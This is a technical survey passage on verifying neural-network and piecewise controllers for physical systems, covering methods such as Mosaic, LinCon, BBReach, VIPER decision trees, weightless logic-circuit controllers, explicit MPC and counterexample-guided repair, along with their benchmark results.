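The condition contains v², but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. A companion algorithm, Mosaic, replaces the curved conditions with linear approximations and passes the result to a standard verifier. Some of the counterexamples the verifier returns may be artefacts of the approximation. Each lies in a region where the ReLU network follows a single affine formula, so Mosaic substitutes that formula and checks the original condition exactly. This check has only as many variables as the network has inputs, however many neurons there are. Given enough time, Mosaic therefore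 settles every such question about a piecewise-affine network.

Teuber and colleagues applied this to networks that advise pilots to climb or descend, each with six hidden layers of 45 neurons. They used an envelope from earlier work on aircraft collision avoidance, assumed that the intruder flies level, and left out "clear of conflict" advisories. Of the eight cases, one for each previous advisory, two were safe: "do not climb" and "do not descend". Each proof took under half an hour, and one needed Mosaic's exact check to dismiss false counterexamples.

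The other six cases were unsafe. Mosaic took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per case to list every region containing a counterexample, and found 5,259 to 49,428 such regions. In one counterexample, the network advised a climb and then a steep descent, which led to a near collision six seconds later. When the intruder was also climbing or descending, a less thorough search found failures even after the two advisories that had passed.

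A network that breaks an envelope is not always dangerous, because the envelope may forbid harmless actions and the loop may never reach the states where the network breaks it. To show that the network is dangerous, someone has to trace an actual run to a violation, as the researchers did for the aircraft. VerSAILLE also needs a known envelope and invariant for the plant, and the largest networks it has verified have 270 ReLU neurons.

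## What is gained by learning a controller made of simple pieces?

The methods described so far search for a safety proof for a network that has already been trained. A designer can also choose the controller's form before training, so that the result is a list of formulas a verifier can use directly. Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2023) did this in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks* with a program called LinCon, which trains a neural network and then replaces it with a list of affine formulas that give exactly the same actions.

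### How LinCon trains a list of formulas

The designer first divides the state space into a grid of boxes, or *cells*. The network's output is not an action but the coefficients of a formula, and the controller then applies

u = b + c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ.

A plant with m actuators needs m such formulas, so the network has m(n + 1) outputs.

The coefficients must be the same throughout each cell. LinCon ensures this with an extra layer in front of the first hidden layer. For each state variable xᵢ, the extra layer computes the edges of the grid interval that contains it:

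lower edge = Lᵢ + ⌊(xᵢ − Lᵢ)/dᵢ⌋ dᵢ, upper edge = lower edge + dᵢ,

where Lᵢ is the lowest value on the grid, dᵢ is the width of a cell, and the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. The rest of the network receives only these edges. Two states in the same cell have the same edges and therefore get the same coefficients, whatever the network's size or activation function. The action can still vary within the cell because the final formula uses x itself.

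LinCon trains the network by *reinforcement learning*, in which a controller learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Standard algorithms work unchanged because the modified network still maps a state to an action. After training, the program runs the network on one state from each cell and records the coefficients, which takes less than 0.05 seconds. One query per cell gives the complete list because the cells are known in advance, unlike the regions of an ordinary ReLU network.

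### A four-cell example

The plant in Tian and colleagues' example has two state variables:

ẋ₁ = x₂ − x₁³, ẋ₂ = u.

Both variables start between 0.7 and 0.9. The controller must bring x₁ into [−0.3, 0.1] and x₂ into [−0.35, 0.05], and it updates its action every 0.2 seconds. The grid covers −2 to 2 in each variable with cells two units wide, so there are four cells. Training produced these formulas, rounded here to three decimals:

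| Cell | Formula |
|---|---|
| x₁ < 0, x₂ < 0 | u = −0.166 − 1.744x₁ − 1.823x₂ |
| x₁ < 0, x₂ ≥ 0 | u = −0.204 − 1.801x₁ − 1.868x₂ |
| x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ < 0 | u = −0.275 − 1.888x₁ − 1.934x₂ |
| x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 | u = −0.295 − 1.902x₁ − 1.944x₂ |

At (0.8, 0.8), the last formula gives u = −3.37, and after one 0.2-second period the state is about (0.79, 0.13). After another period it is (0.69, −0.28), where the third formula applies. The state enters the goal during the ninth period.

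The same formulas work for sets of states. The whole starting box lies in one cell, and u stays constant during each period, so the next value of x₂ is

x₂ + 0.2u = 0.611x₂ − 0.380x₁ − 0.059.

Over the starting box, this lies between 0.026 and 0.225, and both limits are exact. A calculation that used only the range of u, from −3.76 to −2.99, would give [−0.051, 0.302], which is almost twice as wide and extends into another cell. The equation for x₁ is nonlinear, so LinCon passes the plant and the formulas to Flow\*, which encloses the solution, and all the over-approximation comes from the plant.

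Unlike a ReLU network's output, the resulting controller's output can jump at the boundary between two cells. At x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.5, the left cell's formula gives −1.138 and the right cell's gives −1.267. To check whether such jumps made their controllers fragile, Tian and colleagues added random noise to the measured state. The reward fell about as much as it did for ordinary networks.

### LinCon against two network verifiers

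The experiments covered 26 instances from eight benchmarks. Six benchmarks had four network designs each, and the other two, a cart-pole and a quadrotor, had one each. For comparison, Tian and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the same tasks and gave them to Polar and Verisig 2.0, two programs that enclose a network in Taylor models.

LinCon's controllers passed verification in all 26 instances. Polar verified 20 and Verisig 2.0 verified nine. Verisig 2.0 cannot handle ReLU networks, which rules out 12 of the instances, so it succeeded on nine of the 14 it could attempt. The times in seconds for B5, a benchmark with three state variables, show how the programs respond to larger networks:

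| Hidden layers | LinCon | Polar | Verisig 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers of 100 tanh neurons | 3.24 | 38 | 157 |
| 4 layers of 200 tanh neurons | 3.29 | 157 | 1,443 |
| 3 layers of 100 ReLU neurons | 3.28 | 7 | not supported |
| 4 layers of 200 ReLU neurons | 3.29 | 49 | not supported |

LinCon's greatest speedup over Verisig 2.0 was a factor of 438.6, on the larger tanh network. When Verisig 2.0 used 20 processor cores instead of one, the factor fell to 58.1. The paper's text gives the largest speedup over Polar as 47.7, also on this network, but its results table includes a factor of 54.8 on another benchmark. For some small ReLU networks, LinCon was only 1.4 times faster than Polar.

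The controllers earned rewards similar to those of the ordinary networks but took slightly longer to train. For the quadrotor, training took 871 seconds instead of 782.

### How hard were the tasks?

These results compare different controllers for the same tasks. LinCon trained other controllers that were easier to verify, rather than verifying the networks that Polar and Verisig 2.0 could not. That comparison is reasonable for a designer who is free to choose the controller, but it doesn't help someone who already has a network. The choice of network also matters. When Tian and colleagues started training from larger weights, the sets Verisig 2.0 computed became very loose on five of six benchmarks.

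LinCon's verification time hardly depends on the network's size because the verifier never sees the network. Its time depends instead on the plant and the number of pieces. To find out how many pieces each task needed, Tian and colleagues started with a single cell and refined the grid until the trained controller reached a set reward. They did the same for controllers that apply one constant action in each cell:

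| Benchmark | State variables | Cells with affine formulas | Cells with constant actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| B2 | 2 | 4 | 100 |
| CartPole | 4 | 16 | 254 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 1 | 412 |

B1 and the quadrotor each needed only one affine formula for the whole state space. With one cell, the extra layer produces the same output for every state, so the rest of the network always receives the same input. After training, B1's network, with three layers of 100 neurons, therefore only stores three numbers. The quadrotor, which has three control inputs, needs 39. An engineer could look for such a controller with conventional linear design instead of training a network. Even in the four-cell example, the formulas are so similar that the controller is close to a single linear law.

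The sets of starting states were also small. In the CartPole benchmark, three of the four variables start at exactly 0.02, and the pole's angle starts between 0.02 and 0.021 radians. For the quadrotor, six variables start between 0.35 and 0.4 and the other six start at zero. The goal is to rise above an altitude of 0.6. LinCon took 1,054 seconds to compute 15 control steps for the quadrotor, while Polar and Verisig 2.0 had each completed two steps after two hours.

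Verifiers for ordinary networks have since improved. In the 2026 competition, CORA verified a neural quadrotor controller with a starting set 16 times as wide in each of the six varying variables. The results are not directly comparable because the controller and specification were different, but a proof of this kind no longer requires a quadrotor controller to be a single affine law.

The evidence that simple pieces make verification easier is therefore strongest for small systems. CartPole is the best of the four examples in the table because it has nonlinear dynamics and needed 16 different formulas, but the proof covers only a narrow set of starting states.

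### One constant action per cell

Constant actions need more cells than affine formulas but are even easier to analyse. The small loop, x⁺ = 1.2x + u, can show how this works. Suppose a network has learned one action for each of four cells:

| Cell | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| −2 ≤ x < −0.5 | 0.5 | between −1.9 and −0.1 |
| −0.5 ≤ x < 0 | 0.25 | between −0.35 and 0.25 |
| 0 ≤ x < 0.5 | −0.25 | between −0.25 and 0.35 |
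| 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 2 | −0.5 | between 0.1 and 1.9 |

Every next state lies in [−2, 2], so this interval is invariant. The verifier only has to add a known number in each cell, so the proof does not depend on how the network computed that number.

Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022), in *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, used this idea in a program called BBReach. The network has the same kind of extra layer as in LinCon, but its output is the action itself. At each control step, BBReach works as follows:

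1. It cuts each box of reachable states along the grid lines.
2. It runs the network on one state from each piece to obtain that piece's action.
3. It encloses the plant's motion under that constant action in a new box.
4. It merges neighbouring boxes of similar size and position.

For example, if the cells are 0.1 wide, the grid lines cut the box [0.15, 0.25] × [0.15, 0.3] into four pieces. With the plant from the four-cell example and an action of 0.5 on the piece [0.15, 0.2] × [0.2, 0.3], the states in that piece move to [0.172, 0.232] × [0.25, 0.35] in 0.1 seconds. Without merging, the number of boxes grows rapidly from step to step. Merging keeps the number small but adds some over-approximation, because the merged box also covers gaps between the original ones.

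In this method, the verifier splits the state space along the grid. With an ordinary network, a verifier has to search for useful splits, which Marzari and colleagues note can take an exponential number of verification calls in the worst case. The number of grid cells still grows exponentially with the number of state variables, but BBReach queries only the cells that the reachable set enters, which helps as long as that set stays small.

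The BBReach experiments also measured the error from enclosing a network. On the same two-variable plant, the error band in Polar's Taylor model of the network widened from ±0.98 at the third step to ±4.47 at the fourth, while the error band for the plant's motion widened only from ±0.17 to ±0.46. Most of the error in that calculation therefore came from enclosing the network, and using one action per cell removes that error.

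BBReach verified all 28 of its instances, compared with 24 for Polar and 11 for Verisig 2.0. As in the LinCon study, the controllers were different for each approach. BBReach was sometimes slower because some tasks needed a fine grid. For one small ReLU network on B1, it took 43 seconds on a single core, while Polar took three. Tian and colleagues report speedups over Polar of up to 182 times, but that figure compares BBReach on 20 cores with Polar on one. With one core each, the largest speedup was about 45 times.

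LinCon's affine formulas reduced the time further. On B1, LinCon took between two and three seconds per instance, while BBReach took 43 to 53 seconds on one core. The two programs use different software to enclose the plant's motion, so the number of cells may not be the only reason for the difference.

BBReach and LinCon both need a grid before training starts. An earlier program, Trainify, adjusts the grid during training. It starts with large cells, trains a network that gives one action per cell, and builds a graph of the possible moves between cells. An arrow leads from one cell to another if the enclosure of the first cell's next states overlaps the second cell. This graph can be built without analyzing the network, because the action in each cell is known.

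The graph has finitely many cells, so a program can check every path through it, and the result holds for unlimited time. The program can also prove that something eventually happens, such as a car reaching the top of a hill. If the check fails, Trainify splits the cells where the property failed and trains again. Some of these splits are unnecessary, because the enclosures can add arrows to the graph that no real run follows.

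### Decision trees copied from networks

If each test in a decision tree compares one state variable with a threshold, every leaf is a box of states that share one action. The boxes can be large where the action stays the same and small where it changes, unlike the cells of a uniform grid. A verifier can split a set of states along the thresholds, as König and colleagues do in VESPA, and then use one known action for each piece.

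Reinforcement learning usually adjusts a controller by small gradient steps, which suit a network but not a tree. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore train a network first and then copy it into a tree with an algorithm called VIPER:

1. Run the controller and record the states it visits. The first round uses the network, and later rounds use the latest tree.
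2. Ask the network which action it would take in each of those states.
3. Add these examples to the earlier ones and fit a new tree to a weighted sample of them all.
4. Repeat, and keep the tree that performs best.

Using the tree's own runs matters because a small mistake can take it to states that the network would never visit. The weights in the third operation reflect how much is at stake. Let Q(s, a) be the total future reward if the controller takes action a in state s and then follows the network, and let V(s) be the total if it follows the network from the start. The weight of state s is

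V(s) − the smallest value of Q(s, a) over all actions a.

When VIPER trains a decision tree to copy a neural network, it weights each state by the reward that the worst possible action would lose there. If every action in a state leads to much the same result, copying the network badly there does little harm. On the Atari game Pong, an algorithm without these weights needed a tree with 7,967 nodes for a perfect score, while VIPER needed 769.

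The clearest proof in the study is for a simplified version of Pong with five state variables, where a ball bounces around a box and a paddle must stop it from reaching the floor. VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes that played perfectly in 50 simulated games. The ball, the paddle and the tree all follow piecewise-affine rules, so Bastani and colleagues could write the whole system exactly as linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or", and give them to the Z3 solver. They asked whether a ball that starts in the upper half of the box always returns there within 40 steps. If it does, the same argument applies after every return, so the paddle never misses.

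Z3 found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the tree controller's paddle can move back and forth and fail to reach it. The original network did not lose from that start, though it may fail elsewhere. Bastani and colleagues fixed the problem in two separate ways, either by adding one test at the top of the tree so that it takes a safer action there or by making the paddle slightly longer. With either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the controller never loses. Because the tree is small, a person could also find the faulty decision and correct it by hand.

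The proof for a cart-pole was more limited. A tree with a single test and two possible actions earned the maximum reward, and Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up for ten time steps. The proof uses a linear approximation of the plant and ignores the approximation error.

Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove that their cart-pole controllers were stable, but found that neither the network nor the tree was. A controller could get a perfect score in the simulation just by keeping the pole above a certain height. They therefore trained a new tree, with a linear formula at each leaf, to copy a conventional optimal controller. Using a Lyapunov function and a polynomial approximation of the plant, they proved that the system converges to the target under this tree from every state within 0.03 of the target in each variable. The proof depends only on the formula at the leaf containing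 the target, so it is a proof about one linear controller near its target.

Trees can become large on harder tasks. A tree that copied a network for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and earned a reward of 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189. Bastani and colleagues give no safety proof for it. According to *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021), trees made by copying a network perform poorly if a tree cannot approximate the network well. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

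A proof about a decision tree that imitates a network applies only if the tree itself runs on the machine, because the network may act differently. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) avoids this problem by converting a network into a tree that computes the same function. However, an exact tree must represent every distinction the network makes, including those an imitation could leave out.

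### Controllers that compile into logic circuits

A network can also learn a fine division of the state space without storing a separate entry for every cell. Kresse and Lampert (2025), in *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, replace the weighted sums of an ordinary network with small tables of zeros and ones. Their standard design works in four stages:

1. It rescales each state variable and compares it with 63 fixed thresholds. Each comparison gives a 1 if the value is at or above the threshold and a 0 otherwise.
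2. A layer of 1,024 lookup tables processes these bits. Each table reads six of them and uses them as an address to find one of its 64 stored bits, which becomes its output.
3. A second layer of tables does the same with the outputs of the first.
4. The controller divides the final bits into one group per actuator and counts the ones in each group. Another table converts each count into an action.

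With only three thresholds, at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the state 0.2 becomes 110 and the state −0.7 becomes 000. The only possible codes are 000, 100, 110 and 111, one for each of the four cells in the small loop's table of constant actions. If the final stage counted the 1s and mapped the counts 0, 1, 2 and 3 to the actions 0.5, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.5, the controller would be identical to the one in that table.

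Training adjusts the contents of the tables, which bits each table reads, and the conversion from counts to actions. Changing a stored bit makes the output jump, so there is no ordinary gradient to follow. Kresse and Lampert instead estimate how the output would change if a table received a different address. Training this way takes much more computation than running the finished controller, but it works with standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

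The finished controller compiles into a logic circuit. On a small programmable chip, the standard design took two or three clock cycles per action (20 to 30 billionths of a second), not counting the time to convert sensor readings into bits and counts into actions. The circuit also avoids the rounding problem that affects ordinary networks. After the thresholds turn the measurements into bits, every later stage only looks up or counts bits, so the order of the calculations cannot change the result.

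The most important property for verification is that states with the same input bits always get the same action. The 63 thresholds divide each variable into 64 intervals, so a controller with four state variables has about 17 million cells, and one with 12 has about 5 × 10²¹, too many for any program to list. Reachability analysis can avoid listing them all by cutting the current set along the thresholds and running the circuit once for each cell the set touches, without bounding anything inside the circuit. Although each piece of the controller is simple, the calculation can still become too large if the reachable set spreads over many cells.

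Because the circuit represents the controller exactly, an engineer can also change the action in one cell without affecting the others. Kresse and colleagues use this to repair controllers that fail verification.

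## What is lost by restricting a controller to simple pieces?

A grid that divides each state variable into ten intervals has 10,000 cells for a plant with four variables and a trillion for a plant with twelve. With one four-byte action in each cell, the larger table would take four terabytes. An affine formula for that plant has twelve gains and an offset, so storing one in each cell would take 13 times as much space. *Correct-by-Design Synthesis of Neural Network Controllers* (van der Velden, 2020) describes large look-up tables as the main drawback of methods that construct a controller and its proof together.

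Many tasks need far fewer pieces. LinCon flew its simulated quadrotor, which has twelve state variables, with a single affine formula. On harder tasks, however, limiting a controller to a few pieces may make its actions less accurate or lower its reward.

### Regions and memory in explicit MPC

Explicit MPC places region boundaries only where the formula changes, so it avoids the waste of a uniform grid. But each region corresponds to a set of active constraints, so q constraints allow up to 2^q regions. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) points out that the number of constraints grows with the prediction horizon.

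The actual number of regions is usually far below this bound. Karg and Lucia (2018), in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, computed an explicit law for two masses joined by springs, a plant with four state variables and one input. Predicting seven steps ahead involves at least 62 constraints, so the bound is more than 4 × 10¹⁸ regions, but the law has only 2,317.

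The controller still takes up 691.9 kilobytes. Each boundary and each formula requires five numbers. Even if all 2,317 formulas are different, they account for only about 13% of the memory, so most of it describes where the regions are. A search tree would find the right region faster, but Karg and Lucia's software could not compute one for horizons of three or more steps.

A small chip can store only a short list of regions. *Embedded Model Predictive Controller on Low-Cost Low-End Microcontroller for Electrical Drives* (2021) describes a controller for a chip with 32.77 kilobytes of program memory. With a two-step horizon, the control law had 13 regions and took up 15.94 kilobytes, including the code. With three steps it had 59 regions and took up 30.01 kilobytes, and longer horizons did not fit. The limit did little harm in this case, because the two-step and three-step controllers performed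 almost equally well.

Better storage helps to some extent. *Reduced Memory Footprint in Multiparametric Quadratic Programming by Exploiting Low Rank Structure* (2016) uses similarities between the formulas of different regions to cut memory by about a factor of ten on larger problems. But the explicit law must be computed before it can be stored, and Li and You (2026), in *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control*, found this impractical for a chain of masses with twelve state variables, three inputs and a 20-step horizon.

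### How accuracy improves with more pieces

The small loop's controller, u = −x clipped to [−0.5, 0.5], needs only three affine pieces. An approximation with a constant action in each cell needs 50 cells to keep the error in the action within 0.01, and 100 to keep it within 0.005.

The number of cells grows faster when there are several state variables. The error of a constant action is roughly proportional to the width of the cell, so halving the error requires halving the width in every dimension. This multiplies the number of cells by 2ⁿ for n state variables, or by 4,096 for twelve. Affine formulas do better if the controller they approximate is smooth, because their error is proportional to the square of the width. Halving the error then multiplies the number of cells by 2^(n/2), or by 64 for twelve variables.

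MPC laws have kinks where the formula changes, and a grid cell that contains a kink loses much of this advantage. Explicit MPC avoids this by placing its boundaries along the kinks, but then it has to store them all.

A deep network does not store its region boundaries, so extra regions can take little memory. According to a known lower bound that Karg and Lucia use, adding a layer of ten neurons to a network with two inputs can multiply the number of regions by 25 while adding only 110 weights. A controller stored as a list of regions would generally need about 25 times as many entries for the same increase.

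However, these regions share the same weights, so they cannot all be set independently. The network works well only if the control law it approximates has a pattern that the weights can reproduce. The bound is also weak for some useful networks. For four inputs and layers of six neurons, it does not guarantee that the number of regions grows with depth, yet a network of this shape gave one of Karg and Lucia's best results.

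### Storing an MPC law in a network

Karg and Lucia trained networks to imitate two explicit laws, the one for the masses and a 1,638-region law for a pendulum on a cart. They also tried a coarser list, taking the regions of a shorter-horizon law and refitting the formulas to the exact controller's actions. The table gives each controller's memory and its average time to bring the state to the target, relative to the exact law.

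| Controller | Masses: memory (kB) | Masses: relative time | Pendulum: memory (kB) | Pendulum: relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact list | 691.9 | 1 | 444.7 | 1 |
| Coarser list | 431.8 | 1.020 | 191.5 | 1.897 |
| Network with six hidden layers | 1.93 | 1.015 | 4.77 | 1.038 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 2.02 | 1.125 | 5.63 | 1.060 |
| Cubic polynomial | 2.00 | 1.407 | 2.00 | 2.276 |

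For the system of masses, the deep network stores 247 numbers, about 0.3% of the exact law's memory, and takes 1.5% longer to reach the target. For the pendulum, the coarser list needs 40 times as much memory as the deep network and takes nearly twice as long as the exact law. On a cheap microcontroller, the two deep networks computed an action in 1.6 and 3.8 milliseconds.

The networks did not keep the exact laws' guarantees. In simulation, they respected all the limits from 97.7% as many starting states as the exact law did for the masses, and 95.1% as many for the pendulum. Karg and Lucia also identified smaller sets of starting states from which none of their validation runs broke a limit. These runs do not prove safety, but Karg and Lucia concluded from them, with over 99.9% confidence, that a random run from these sets has at least a 98.5% chance of staying within the limits for the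 masses and a 97.0% chance for the pendulum.

Li and You did obtain a proof for a plant with two state variables, whose explicit law has 115 regions. They trained a network with 177 parameters to imitate this law, whose formulas alone could need up to 345 numbers if listed region by region. To leave room for error, they trained the network on a version of the law with slightly tighter limits on the action. They then used mixed-integer programs to prove that the network's action never exceeds the real limit and never differs from the exact law's by more than about 0.0009.

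Every run from a large invariant set therefore converges to a region covering 1% of that set's area. In simulation, the runs continued to the target.

Li and You derive the first explicit bounds on the network size sufficient to imitate an MPC law with a closed-loop guarantee. For this plant, one network that satisfies the bounds has about 10¹⁵ parameters, far more than the network described above. The bounds also grow quickly with the number of state variables, n. At a fixed width, halving the permitted error multiplies the depth by about 2^(n/2), which is 64 for twelve variables. The bounds apply to the worst case, so a trained network can be much smaller, but its accuracy then has to be checked separately.

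For the chain with twelve state variables, Li and You trained networks with 77,187 parameters and measured their errors on sampled states, without a proof. Starting far from the target, an ordinary network had a total cost within 0.01% of the MPC controller's. But starting 0.001 from the target, it accumulated about 340 times the MPC controller's cost in one experiment and 560 times in another, because it came to rest slightly off target.

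Stretching the network's inputs near the target and shrinking its outputs there largely fixed this problem. The cost from nearby starts was then within 4% of the MPC controller's, but the largest errors farther away increased. An explicit list does not have this problem, because MPC follows a single linear formula near the target and the list stores that formula exactly.

Training a network can also require a lot of data. *Data-driven learning of feedback maps for explicit robust predictive control* used 735,105 samples for a plant with only four state variables.

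### Do simple controllers earn less reward?

Reinforcement learning lacks the exact target that an MPC law gives a network to imitate, so researchers compare the rewards that different kinds of controller earn on the same task.

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduced SYMPOL, which trains a decision tree directly instead of copying it from a network. The tree makes yes-or-no decisions when it runs, but the training algorithm treats them as gradual so that it can calculate a gradient. The table compares average scores for SYMPOL's trees, copied trees with a maximum depth of eight, and ordinary networks. Higher scores are better, so negative scores are better when they are closer to zero.

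| Task | SYMPOL tree | Copied tree | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 476 | 500 |
| MountainCar | 94 | 96 | 95 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −75 | −72 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −854 | −191 |
| LunarLander | −57 | −150 | 241 |

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports the same scores for SYMPOL. SYMPOL's trees match the networks on the first two tasks and nearly match them on Acrobot. They do clearly worse on Pendulum and much worse on LunarLander, where a spacecraft has to land gently and a score of 200 usually counts as success.

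The LunarLander gap must come from where each controller switches actions, not from the tree's use of a constant action in each region, because the network also has to choose from a few fixed actions. A tree tests one variable at a time, so it needs many tests to approximate a slanted boundary, such as a limit on falling speed that depends on height. Marton and colleagues say that their method may not be ideal for tasks that model physical relationships. The method did well on grid-world tasks, where a typical test is whether a particular square contains lava. On one of these, the tree scored 0.953 and the network 0.760.

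The trees were also small, averaging about 50 nodes. Larger trees can do better on some physical tasks. Bastani and colleagues made one for a running robot, and its reward came close to the network's.

Kresse and Lampert tested their weightless controllers, which give a constant action in each cell, on five simulated walking and running robots. They trained ten controllers of each kind per task. The median rewards, in thousands, were:

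| Task | Ordinary network | Low-precision network | Weightless controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 6.2 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| Ant | 5.6 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Walker2d | 5.0 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Hopper | 2.8 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 11.5 | 10.5 | 7.5 |

On four of the five tasks, including Humanoid with its 376 inputs, the weightless controller did about as well as the ordinary network. On HalfCheetah it learned to run, but more slowly. A circuit with 16 times as many lookup tables per layer and about four times as many input thresholds raised the median to over 10.3, close to the low-precision network's result.

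Kresse and Lampert think the smaller circuit was too small to represent a good enough controller. Earlier low-precision networks did well on this task with only three bits per action, so a shortage of distinct actions seems a less likely explanation. The result suggests that keeping the action constant within each cell need not reduce the reward if the controller has enough cells.

### Jumps in the action

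Neighbouring formulas in an explicit MPC law agree at their shared boundary, so the law is continuous. Fabiani and Goulart note that the largest gain of any continuous piecewise-affine law limits how fast the action can change with the state. A small measurement error therefore causes only a limited change in the action. If each cell instead has its own constant action, even a tiny error near a boundary can make the action jump.

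Jumps can also prevent the state from settling. Suppose the small loop, x⁺ = 1.2x + u, uses the earlier table of four constant actions, with u = 0.25 just below zero and u = −0.25 just above it. A run that starts at 0.2 continues

−0.01, 0.238, 0.036, −0.207, 0.001, −0.248, …

The state stays between −0.35 and 0.35, so the loop is safe, but the state never settles. Smaller cells would reduce the movement but not end it, because the action is constant within each cell, so the distance between any two states in the same cell grows by a fifth per step. A single affine formula around zero, such as u = −x, lets the state settle. In a real machine, continual switching can waste energy and wear out the actuators.

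Judging by rewards in simulation, jumps often do little harm. When Kresse and Lampert added random noise to the measurements, weightless controllers generally did as well as ordinary networks or better. The main exception was a smaller circuit on Humanoid, which lost more reward when the noise was high. These tests may not detect wear on the actuators, because the reward does not measure it directly.

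Some tasks even benefit from a jump in the controller's output. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle and should steer left if it starts left of centre and right if it starts right of centre. A continuous controller that does this must steer straight ahead from some position in between, which takes the car into the obstacle. A piecewise controller can avoid this by switching abruptly from left to right.

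### Controllers that use camera images

Dividing the inputs into cells is infeasible when they are the pixels of an image. A small greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels has 7,056 values. Even if the controller only distinguished dark pixels from light ones, there would be 2⁷⁰⁵⁶ possible images, a number with more than 2,000 digits. The cells would also have little physical meaning, because a slight turn of the camera can change most of the pixels while the vehicle's position stays the same.

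A designer can instead use a network to estimate the state and a simple rule to act on that estimate, as in the taxiing aircraft, but the network remains the part that is hard to verify.

Logic circuits like those in weightless controllers can also process images directly. According to Kresse and Lampert, researchers have mostly used such circuits to classify small images and tables of data, and the circuits are hard to scale up because training them takes so much computation. The five robots in their tests all receive numerical measurements, so the results do not show how much reward such a controller would lose with a camera.

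### Are the tasks with proofs too easy?

König and colleagues tested their tree verifier on CartPole and MountainCar, where SYMPOL's trees score as well as ordinary networks. LinCon's controllers also matched ordinary networks on their own benchmarks. On tasks like these, restricting a controller to simple pieces seems to reduce performance little.

However, these tasks may be too easy to reveal a loss, since a single test or formula was enough for some of them. The larger losses appear on LunarLander and HalfCheetah, where neither study attempted a proof.

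The Humanoid result leaves the question open, because a controller can match a network's reward and still be very hard to verify. With 376 inputs, the standard encoding allows about 10⁶⁷⁹ cells, and the robot might reach an enormous number of them. Kresse and colleagues demonstrated their verification and repair method on three much smaller systems: a cruise control, a spacecraft docking in two dimensions and a car moving in a plane.

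A more informative experiment would use one task of intermediate difficulty, such as LunarLander. Researchers could enlarge a tree until it matched the network's score, then test whether a verifier could still prove the tree safe. Marton and colleagues measured rewards on LunarLander without attempting safety proofs, and König and colleagues attempted proofs only on the two easier tasks.

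## What can be done when the proof fails?

A proof can fail even when the controller is safe, because the over-approximation may include unsafe states that the system never reaches. König and colleagues measured how often this happens with decision trees. In their MountainCar task, a car has to build up speed in a valley to reach the top of a hill within 200 steps. They simulated 1,024 runs from each starting region that the verifier could not verify, and 98.6% of these regions contained a real failure. Over-approximation mattered more on CartPole. There, they took the part of the starting set that led to the first reported violation and split it into 16 smaller boxes. In 16 of 21 cases, the verifier then got past the step where it had reported the violation.

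When the proof fails, a designer can search for a concrete failing run or repeat the analysis with smaller boxes. If the controller can be changed, the designer can also change it without knowing whether it is actually unsafe, because a change that makes the proof succeed is enough either way. The main difficulty is finding which action to change.

### The mistake can come long before the violation

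Take the small loop, x⁺ = 1.2x + u, with the safe set [−3, 3] and actions between −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose the controller correctly applies −0.5 everywhere above 0.5, except that training has left it applying 0 between 2 and 2.3. A run from 2.2 goes

2.2, 2.64, 2.668, 2.702, 2.742, 2.790, 2.848, 2.918, 3.002.

The state leaves the safe set at the eighth step, but only the first action is wrong. From 2.64 onwards, the controller pushes back as hard as it can. The states beyond ±2.5 form this problem's *losing set*, from which no later action can prevent a violation.

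A rule that blocks any action leading directly to an unsafe state would first intervene at 2.918, when it is too late. Blocking any action that leads into the losing set would move the first intervention to 2.2. This needs only one step of lookahead, but it requires knowing the losing set. Kresse and colleagues point out that computing this set exactly can be intractable, and that no algorithm can do it for sufficiently general systems.

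### Retraining on the failures

The usual way to fix a learned controller is to search for failures, retrain on them and search again. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) notes that if a verifier does the searching and the process ends, the result is safe. In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) proved that the process ends for linear models and single ReLU neurons if the verifier always returns the worst violation. They also proved that it can go on forever for ReLU networks with an unbounded set of inputs. They left open the case that matters most for controllers, a ReLU network with a bounded set of inputs.

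Retraining can also break what already worked. Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry (2021), in *Safe-by-Repair*, warn that retraining can cycle between two safety properties, gaining one and losing the other each time. Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, designed a method to avoid this. It divides the starting states into regions and tries to verify each one, then makes random changes to the network's weights and penalises any change that threatens a region already verified.

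When Lu and colleagues tested the repair method, the regions that had passed verification still passed afterwards. The method repaired 81.4% of the failing regions for an underwater vehicle, but only 23.5% for a version of MountainCar. Lu and colleagues suggest that finding one controller that succeeds from every starting state may be hard or even impossible.

### VESPA: training from the states before the failure

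VESPA, a program by König and colleagues, retrains decision trees. As its verifier splits the reachable boxes along the tree's thresholds, it records the actions that led to each one. If a box leaves the safe set, VESPA takes the part outside and runs the plant backwards through the recorded actions to find an earlier region it came from. Half of the new training runs start in such regions, and the other half start from the ordinary starting states so that retraining does not make the tree worse at handling those states.

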